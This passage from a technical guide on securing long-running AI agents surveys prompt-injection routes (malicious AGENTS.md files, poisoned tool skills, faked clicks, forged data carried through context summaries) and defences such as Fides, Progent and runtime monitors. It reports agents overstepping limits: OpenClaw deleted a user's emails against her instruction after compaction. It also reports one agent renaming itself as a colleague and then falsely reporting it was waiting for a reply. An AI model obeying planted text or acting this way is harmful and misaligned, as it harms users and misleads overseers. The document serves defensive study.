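Many assistants also load an instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md`, from whatever folder they open. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes finding a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder, where it had led a coding agent to try to install a known malicious package. Nobody knew how the file got there, but the company showed that a website could have put it there without a click, and reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The company also reports that about half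 its customers run an agent inside Downloads. That figure is doubtful, because elsewhere the article says that half is the share of companies where employees use such assistants at all.

Browsers usually mark downloaded files so that the operating system can warn people before running them. An assistant could check for that mark before it follows the instructions in a file, so Forever Security seems too pessimistic when it says the assistants' makers have nothing to patch.

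Tool descriptions, which a model reads to learn what each tool does, were also safe when the agent's developer wrote them all. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious *skill*, an add-on for OpenClaw, could silently replace a legitimate one and answer a harmless request with an attacker's text. The paper cites an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-made tools. The audit counted many kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show how many descriptions contain planted instructions.

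The input can also be a click. Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the assistant never checked whether a click came from the user, so another browser extension could fake one and make it read the user's email (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

| Input | Old author | New author | Moment of change |
|---|---|---|---|
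| Issues and proposed changes | The developer and colleagues | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site | The project accepts outside contributions, or a pipeline starts running the assistant on them |
| Instruction file | The project's owner | Any website that the user or a browsing agent visits | Someone starts the assistant in the Downloads folder |
| Tool description | The agent's developer | Anyone who publishes a tool | The user installs or updates a tool |
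| Click | The user | Any other extension in the browser | The user installs another extension |

### Detecting planted instructions

One response is to scan incoming text for anything that looks like a planted instruction. Like the first Shellshock patch, this checks the content instead of establishing where it came from.

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it, an agent performs ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack (team chat) environments. The benchmark plants instructions where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email, and pairs user tasks with attacks in more than 900 combinations. A program then checks the final state of the environment, for example whether money moved. The *attack success rate* is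 the share of these pairs in which the attacker achieved their goal, and *utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completed.

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites each attack repeatedly, guided only by whether the previous attempt succeeded, which a real attacker could often observe. With few attempts and no access to the models' internals, it raised the attack success rate against many defences that had looked strong in fixed tests.

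Models have become more resistant. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and none of 20 attacks succeeded against either model, even without a defence. But the test was small and used a fixed attack. If the trials were independent, no successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%. Under attack, the models also made seven tool calls that the attacker wanted, but the paper's separate authorizer blocked them.

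The evaluation in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) is closer to what a persistent agent faces, because an attacking model gets up to six attempts at each of 949 scenarios and revises its attack each time.

### Tracking who wrote each piece of data

*Information-flow control* labels data when it enters the system and keeps the label attached as programs copy and combine the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, an agent that uses this method. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A *confidentiality* label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

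The harness checks two rules before a tool call:

- It allows a call with serious consequences only if the decision to make the call, and the inputs that matter, are trusted.
- It allows data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

Integrity labels can supply the record of authorship that the harness needs to check the planner's assumption, v = 1. The difficulty is that reading one stranger's email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. Fides avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the planning model. Suppose a user asks it to check three recent emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

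1. The email tool returns the messages with the label U. The harness stores their text in variables, and the planning model sees only the variables' names.
2. The planning model asks a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The harness restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads that answer. It is still untrusted, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the inbox.
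4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the variable's name. The harness checks the rules, fills in the contents and runs the call.

A stranger can still get a false meeting into the calendar this way. The integrator has to decide that this is acceptable and write a rule that permits it.

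CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates the two models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this pattern to the programmer Simon Willison. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model processes outside data. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. An email could therefore supply a false value, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the interpreter's language is modelled on Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

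In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against Fides, excluding cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. When Fides's rules were switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against it, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. The tested version left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

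These rules track data that the agent copies or combines, but they don't prevent leaks through the agent's choices. If an agent visits one website when a medical result is positive and another when it is negative, someone watching the visits learns the result even though the agent sent no labelled data. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because blocking such leaks would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

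### Where the labels come from

Fides's perfect result depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a fair test of whether the rules work when the labels are right, but an integrator has no such list of attacks, so the result doesn't measure how often an integrator's labels would be right.

Many wrong labels will probably come from sources that mix text from different authors. *Agentic AI and Security* describes an attack on an internal issue tracker that automatically imported support tickets from the public. An integrator who labelled the tracker "staff" would have labelled the attacker's ticket as trusted. Similarly, mail servers can often confirm that an email came from a colleague's organisation, but they can't detect whether the colleague forwarded or pasted in a stranger's text.

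Some text may never get an appropriate label. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration, standing instructions and tool descriptions are trusted. If a harness loads an `AGENTS.md` file as part of its standing instructions, the file in the Downloads folder would be trusted too. The rules would then let the agent follow instructions in that file or in a malicious tool description.

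Labelling a source with everyone who can write to it is safer than listing only the people who normally do. Costa and colleagues describe labels of this kind, which combine by adding the lists together. If Ann and Ben can write to one document and anyone can write to another, anyone could have influenced a summary of both. New sources should start as untrusted, and the integrator should review the labels whenever write access changes. To test the labels, the integrator can send a harmless marked sentence from an outside account through every available route, including imports and forwarding, and check that it arrives labelled as untrusted.

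### Deriving permissions from the user's request

A different approach is to work out which actions the user's request needs and block the rest. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this with a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Their example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. A language model reads the request and the list of tools, but no outside data. It writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
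2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding permission to read email, look up the account and post to Slack.
3. A *solver*, a program that decides logical questions, compares the policies. The new one allows calls that the old one didn't, so it needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. The solver confirms that the new policy allows nothing extra, so the change takes effect automatically.
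5. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for this and proposes permission to send email, the solver finds an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Writing A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, an automatic change from P to P′ requires

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. This holds even if an attacker has misled the model that writes the policies.

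On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility, although in this test the approver accepted every policy expansion. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports another team's test of Progent with handwritten policies, in which no attacks succeeded either.

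Progent doesn't need labels, but it assumes that the user's request is harmless and clear enough to show what the user wants. In a long-running agent, a summary may have reworded that request before the agent updates its policy. Whoever approves an expansion of the policy has to know whether it is legitimate, which in the example means knowing who wrote the to-do list. When an agent works overnight, nobody is available to approve expansions, so its operator would have to refuse them automatically and accept that some tasks will fail.

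Attacks that stay within the policy still work. Shi and colleagues mention tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid choices. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, gives more serious examples. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, its checks reduced the reported attack success rates for two models from 46.5% and 44.1% to zero. Yet planted instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, and the benchmark didn't count these diversions. In nine workspace cases, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. The rules allowed these calls because they restricted the agent's actions without checking who had requested them.

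### Keeping dangerous capabilities apart

An integrator can also limit the damage without identifying any author. Willison's term "lethal trifecta" refers to an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. The text can tell the agent to find the data and send it out. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, discusses a rule against giving one agent all three:

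¬(private ∧ untrusted ∧ outside)

To apply it, the integrator records which of the three capabilities each tool provides, even indirectly. A comment on an issue may be public, and loading an image can send data out if the image's web address contains that data. If the agent has all three capabilities, the integrator removes one or divides the work.

For example, one agent might search the web without access to private code and write a report for a second agent that can read the code but can't go online. The second agent still receives untrusted text through the report. It can't send the code out, but if its notes later reach an agent that can, the system again combines untrusted text, private code and external access. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends that a person read the report before the second agent uses it. The integrator should therefore apply the rule to all agents that share files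 or stored notes, and to everything a persistent agent does with the same memory.

The rule doesn't require judging individual messages, so it is the easiest of these methods to check before deployment. Its main weakness is that it only addresses leaks, so an agent with no private data and no outside connection can still delete files when a stranger asks it to.

### What the protection costs

The figures for Fides show how much utility an agent may lose. Costa and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-4o and no attacks. The middle column shows results for an ordinary agent that follows the same rules but doesn't hide untrusted data from its planning model.

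| Tasks | Utility without rules | Ordinary agent with rules | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, Fides completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised Fides's travel score from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

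A better model won't help with tasks that the rules deliberately block. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Fides refuses the payment because the file is untrusted. Progent can allow it if someone approves expanding the agent's permissions, which partly explains why Progent loses so little utility. The approver then has to judge whether the bill is genuine.

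Simple rules can also reduce utility. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of permitted payees reduced utility without attacks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The models had already resisted every attack in that test, so the list only made the measured results worse. It might still be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, because a 20-case test can establish little.

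AutoDojo found that attacks got past defences much more often when the user's request left decisions to text an attacker could write than when it specified exactly what to do. The blocked tasks are therefore often the most dangerous to allow. If the user asks the agent to "Pay Ann £40", the harness can check the recipient and amount against the request, but if the user asks it to "Pay whatever bills arrive", anyone who can send a bill can choose both.

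An integrator can decide which tasks to automate by checking who supplies the important details. The agent can act alone when the user has specified them, and prepare a draft for approval when they come from outside text. Each draft should show where its details came from, since otherwise the user can't tell a real bill from a false one. There should also be few enough drafts for the user to read properly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approvals without reading them, which would let the sender of a false bill control the payment.

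## Checking the assumption that a component runs only briefly

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile defence battery protecting the air base there never engaged the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traces the failure to a rounding error that grew for as long as the battery stayed on.

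After detecting a possible Scud, the battery's computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked only in that area, the *range gate*. The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second, and the computer had only 24 binary digits for converting the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, so the computer lost a little time on every tenth:

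- The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- Its time was wrong by 0.3433 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth.
- This error moved the range gate by 687 metres. A shift of about 137 metres, which took 20 hours to build up, was enough to lose the target.

The 687-metre shift implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At GAO's figure of 3,750 miles per hour for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large.

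The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in each place. They built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and it was supposed to move often to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally put the batteries in permanent positions.

Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed the range gate shifting by 20% after 8 hours. At that rate it would reach 50%, the point where tracking failed, after 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this, because they assumed that other users ran their systems for less than 8 hours at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

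A contract would probably have prevented this failure. With one such as "assuming a restart at least every 8 hours, the range gate shifts by no more than 20%", the crew could have checked the assumption with a watch. The reviewers of Ariane 5's navigation unit lacked the new rocket's trajectory, but the Patriot crew knew how long their battery had been running and needed only to know the limit.

### What changes when an agent keeps running

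A component that was built for short runs relies on the conditions at the start still holding at the end. For a condition a and every time t until the component stops, the assumption is

holds(a, start) ⇒ holds(a, t)

The assumption that a component runs only briefly nearly always holds in a five-minute run. Over several days, an agent's context window fills up, and compaction replaces the user's instructions with a summary. Notes the agent saved on Monday affect what it does on Friday, when they may be out of date. An access key issued for one job still works after the job ends, so an agent following a planted instruction can use it. Small mistakes also have more time to cause further mistakes.

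The Patriot's error grew steadily with running time, but an agent can work correctly for a week and then lose an important instruction in a single compaction. An integrator may therefore need to measure an agent's lifetime in steps and compactions as well as hours.

### From ten steps to a thousand

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N steps succeed with probability p^N. Small differences in p then matter enormously:

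| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A test with ten-step runs can barely distinguish the last two rows. Suppose an integrator watches 100 such runs and sees no failures. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of steps fail. At a 0.3% failure rate, only 5% of thousand-step runs would succeed, so the success rate on these longer runs could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Showing that it is at least 90%, with the same confidence, would take about 28,000 steps without a failure.

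Even this calculation overstates how much short tests reveal, because p may change during a run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models' accuracy per step changes over long tasks, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicted 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%.

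The formula can also be too pessimistic. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected subtasks. Excluding chains that no model passed, the success rate on the longest chains was 74%, 33 percentage points higher than the product of the rates for the separate subtasks. Part of the gap may come from how they built the chains. Successful runs typically needed only 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so agents could apparently skip some of the work.

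*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption of independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". An integrator can use p^N to see that a short test is too weak, but not to predict how a long run will go.

Mistakes can also stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs, the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after a further 67% of the run. These figures are approximate because a language model labelled the runs, but they suggest that a test covering only the first third of a task would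 often include the mistake and end before the failure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends that evaluations match the length of runs in real use. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, although training them to remember helped.

### An inbox too large for the context window

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway and continued after she sent several orders to stop from her phone. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended its processes.

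In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she was not completely sure of the cause. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

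Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them, and Fortune (2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

An experiment supports Yue's explanation, although it can't confirm what happened in her case. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar task and instruction, and compacted the conversation when it passed 100,000 *tokens* (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word, that a model processes). A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails after compaction in 30.

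Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it, compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction just after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Keeping the instruction in context helps a lot, but it does not replace a program that blocks unapproved deletions.

### Which instructions a summary loses

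A summary is supposed to let the agent continue its task, and a rule about what not to do is easy to leave out because the agent can continue without it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how omitting such rules affects behaviour. Each scenario gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action.

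None of the seven models broke a rule while the full conversation was available. After one compaction, they broke rules in 30% of runs. In a separate test, the rate reached 78% after four compactions. The summaries were short, which made the problem worse. When Chen varied their length, the violation rate rose from 7% with a 300-word limit to 28% with a 15-word limit.

Chen also separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long conversation. The model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in a long conversation without compaction. It broke rules 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from its summary, and never when Chen put the rule back. It also broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries, compared with 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. An integrator who switches to a cheaper summarizer is therefore replacing a component that affects safety, even if the agent's main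 model stays the same.

Models mostly kept following rules that they already follow because of their training, such as not revealing personal data. Violations of these rules rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for rules specific to an organisation. A test that checks only whether the agent still refuses obviously harmful requests would miss most of this increase.

Ordinary benchmarks can also miss this problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding and research agents that compacted their context after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Compacting earlier made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on one benchmark when it compacted early. Agents can usually recover their progress by rereading the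 files they have written, but their instructions may exist only in the conversation.

One benchmark asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first summary, so the lost rules don't explain the cheating.

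Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A good benchmark score is therefore no evidence that an agent will still follow an instruction to stay out of a particular folder after compaction.

Overall, 81% of those instructions survived, whereas only 17% did in Wang and colleagues' main tests. They mostly used smaller summarizers, and they inserted instructions into long conversations about other things, which probably made them easier to lose. Yet when they used instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no summarizer kept more than 28.6%. Because the rates vary so widely, integrators should measure the rate for their own summarizer, prompt and kind of work.

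Two fixes carry the rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's constraints and append them after each compaction, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen's *constraint pinning* copies each rule word for word into the new context and checks that it is still there. Pinning reduced violations to zero in the main tests and added about 47 tokens per rule. Agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

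Pinning works only if somebody can identify the rule and state it. It also keeps the rule in the same stream of text as everything else. When a fake operator message later cancelled the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered the rate only to 10%, because the model still had to infer from the text who sent each message.

### An authorizer that mistakes a summary for the user

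Progent, which derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, seems to avoid this weakness because it enforces the permissions outside the model. But it has to know what the user asked for. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, examined how it finds out. It reads the latest message labelled as coming from the user, a position they call the *request slot*. For a text x, Progent assumes

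in_slot(x) ⇒ author(x) = user

Compaction makes this assumption false. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Every one added the model's summary to the conversation as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses does the same.

In their example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The conversation later fills the context window and is summarized. The summary accurately mentions the blocked payment but lists it as unfinished work. When the user makes another request, Progent derives a new policy from the summary, and that policy permits a payment to the attacker.

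Both components work as specified. The summarizer is specified to produce a useful account of the conversation, and Progent is specified to enforce what the user asked for, provided that the user wrote the text it reads. After compaction, no component guarantees that the user wrote that text. Composing the two contracts would expose this gap only if they recorded who wrote each text.

The result depends on Fei and colleagues' choice to derive a new policy for each request. Progent's own integrations derive the first policy once per session, and a summary can't change a policy that already exists. The researchers chose differently because agents with a fixed policy completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 for agents with a new policy for each request. Their choice seems reasonable for a persistent agent, which has to serve requests that nobody knew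 about at the start.

An experiment checked that the summary's position was responsible by putting the same summaries in different places. A summary in the request slot led to a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases, but a summary placed as the result of a tool call never did. When a small model wrote the summaries, planted instructions succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it, so Progent gave almost no protection.

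Stronger summarizers recognised planted instructions. Two newer models flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, and the resulting policies rarely included it. An attacker can get around this by writing plain data instead of an instruction. In the clearest test:

1. The user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, gives a different account number and no instructions.
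3. The harness compacts the conversation, and the summary records both numbers.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. When a newer model wrote the policies, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it. These figures count permissions, not completed payments. When an agent acted on policies derived from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

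### Why a better summary would not be enough

Identical text from two authors has to get the same response from a model that sees only the text, as with the request to send invoices to a new accountant. Fei and colleagues proved a more general version, which also covers texts that are merely similar. For any authorizer that sees text without a record of its author,

P(accept real) − P(accept forged) ≤ D

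Here D (the total variation distance) measures how different the real and forged versions are, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.1 for notices from a landlord, an authorizer that accepts 95% of the real notices must also accept at least 85% of the forged ones. Some authorizer achieves this bound.

This explains why the summarizers caught instructions but missed forged data. An instruction to pay a stranger looks unlike anything a landlord would send, so D is large. A forged account number can look exactly like a real one, so D is close to 0. Improving the summarizing prompt or the model can't fix this, because both work only with the text.

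### Carrying the user's words across

The repair by Fei and colleagues gives the agent and the authorizer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, and the authorizer receives only what the user wrote:

1. When a user's message arrives, the harness attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key. The agent can't read the key, so it can't produce a valid code for a forged message.
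2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the user's messages word for word and adds another code that covers the complete list in order.
3. Before Progent derives a policy, a *gate* checks the codes, the order and the number of messages. If anything is wrong, Progent gets an empty policy that permits no tool calls.

The codes on messages stop an attacker from forging messages, the check on order stops an old message from replacing a newer one, and the count stops an attacker from removing the user's last message, which might be a cancellation. The researchers call the resulting property *request integrity*, which means the authorizer receives the complete authenticated text or nothing.

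They tested the gate on 40 attacked runs from the AgentDojo benchmark:

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
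| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

Just moving the summary out of the request slot did almost as well as the gate in this test. It did worse in the rent test, where the latest message asked for a payment without naming the recipient, and every resulting policy left the recipient unrestricted. The gate supplied the user's earlier message, which contained the account number. The agent tried to pay the attacker 34 times, and the gate's policies blocked every attempt.

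The gate can't help when the user leaves a decision to a document. If the user says "pay whatever account the notice gives", the authorizer still has to judge the notice, and the bound still applies unless something authenticates the landlord. Text the user pastes into a message also counts as the user's own. The evaluation replayed benchmark sessions, so the gate still needs testing in a working product and over much longer runs.

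OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, a program that reviews Codex's actions. Since October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words. In tests with an altered summary, the earlier version approved 5 of the attacker's 33 calls and the later one approved none. Fei and colleagues found that such a filter works as well as their gate as long as the messages stay inside one program. If the harness saves them to a file that the agent can edit, an attacker may be able to insert or replay messages, so the codes become necessary. A harness can avoid this by keeping the user's messages where the agent can't write.

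### Memories that outlast their source

Stored notes raise the same problem over a longer period. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets an agent to save false or malicious text that it will read in a later session. For example, an agent might read a forged notice on Monday and save "landlord's account: 4471" in its notes. On Friday the note looks like something the agent already knows, and the original notice may be gone.

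Fei and colleagues point out that some harnesses load notes as user messages. Claude Code does this with a project's instruction file, which the agent can edit, so an attacker who influences the file can put text where an authorizer trusts it. They also cite Louck's proof that no check on a memory's content or history is reliable once an agent has reworded text from an untrusted source. The harness therefore has to record the author when it saves the note. Other work they cite found that agents sometimes record permissions nobody gave them, even without an attacker.

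Saving a rule in memory doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it either. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw told her it had saved a rule requiring it to get explicit approval before acting. In one of Chen's tests, violations rose by 45 percentage points when compaction summarized a rule that had come from memory. The harness would need to reload such a rule after every compaction, and an authorizer would need to enforce it.

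### Writing a lifetime into the contract

A useful contract states the limit as a number or an event that the integrator can check. "Not intended for long sessions" is too vague to check, as was the Army's warning about "very long run times". The limits below are examples, and the right values depend on the component.

| What to limit | Contract line | Test before reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | At most 200 steps per task | Run complete tasks of that length |
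| Compactions | At most two before a restart | Lower the token limit to force compactions early |
| Age | Restart at least every 24 hours | Move the clock forward in a test environment |
| Credentials | The key expires when the task ends, and after two hours at most | Try to use the key afterwards |
| Approvals | Each approval covers one action and lapses after a day | Try to use it twice, and again a day later |
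| Memories | Each note keeps its author and date, and notes from outside text expire after a week | Save a marked note and look for it in later sessions |
| Instructions | The user's messages reach the authorizer word for word | Compare the text before and after compaction |

The step and compaction limits should come from the longest runs that somebody has tested. To test compaction, the integrator can give the agent a rule against some action, force several compactions and then request that action, using harmless copies of the tools. Even if the agent obeys in all 100 independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. That may be too high for an agent that can delete files, in which case the authorizer should enforce the rule.

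A permission should expire unless somebody renews it, since an old one gives the agent power it may no longer need, but a prohibition should stay in force until the user withdraws it or the task it covers ends. If prohibitions also expired after a week, the agent might regain access to a folder because nobody repeated the instruction to leave it alone.

Restarting an agent also achieves less than restarting a Patriot battery, which set the clock back to zero. A new session clears the agent's context but leaves its notes, its keys and any files it has changed. It can also remove the user's instructions, which the harness must supply again from the original text. The contract should list what a restart clears and what it keeps.

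Short limits can also cause failures. If a key expires while an agent is moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. The contract should identify steps that the agent can't safely leave unfinished, so the harness can check before each one that the key will last long enough.

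## Monitoring assumptions at run time and acting when one fails

An assumption can hold when an integrator installs a component and become false a month later, for example because somebody puts a proxy in front of the gateway, gives a contractor access to the staff folder, or leaves the agent running over a holiday. A *runtime monitor* can catch some of these changes because it checks a written property while the system runs. The general technique, *runtime verification*, is older than language-model agents. It compares the events of one run with a formula as they happen, so it doesn't prove that every possible run satisfies the formula.

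ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built for agents that use tools, applies this technique to assume-guarantee contracts. It keeps the assumption separate from the guarantee, so it can report which one failed.

### From a written condition to a running check

ContrAgent builds assumptions and guarantees from *predicates*, yes-or-no tests that ordinary code runs on each event without calling a model. Some test what the agent did, such as which tool it called, with what inputs and how many times. Others test what the environment supplied, such as whether a tool's result matches a pattern or whether the caller holds a permission. Guarantees may use both kinds, but assumptions may use only predicates about the environment, which includes any other agents.

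Several predicates in the catalogue suit the limits a persistent agent needs, including those for the number of tokens used, the time since an event and the recorded source of a document. The catalogue has no predicate for compactions, so an integrator who wants to limit them would need the harness to report each compaction.

A predicate describes a single moment. To describe a whole session, ContrAgent combines predicates using *linear temporal logic over finite traces*, which adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". A trace is the ordered list of the agent's actions and their results, and it is finite because sessions end. For example, if an agent promises to eventually confirm a refund, it can still keep that promise while the session runs, but it has broken the promise if the session ends without a confirmation.

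The main example is an agent that issues refunds. Its guarantee has three parts: an approval must occur, no refund may come before it, and no refund may exceed $42. This can be written as

(¬refund until approve) ∧ always(refund → amount ≤ 42)

Every such formula has an equivalent *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one event at a time. Three states are enough for the first half of this formula:

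| Current state | After an approval | After a refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Failed | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The session meets the condition if it ends in the "Approved" state. The monitor has to remember only the current state and a few counters, so checking the ten-thousandth call takes no longer than checking the first. (ContrAgent's code keeps the unfinished part of the formula instead of building the whole automaton. This does the same job but may report a violation later than the earliest possible moment.)

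Integrators can write the formulas by hand or have a language model generate them from a policy document. ContrAgent then translates each formula back into English for a person to review.

### Telling a failed assumption from a broken guarantee

Halfway through a session, a formula may be false but still able to become true, as when no approval has occurred yet. ContrAgent therefore acts only on failures that nothing later can repair. It gives each contract one of three verdicts:

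- *Idle* means that the assumption has failed for good.
- *Fail* means that the guarantee has failed for good and the assumption hasn't.
- *Active* means that neither has failed for good.

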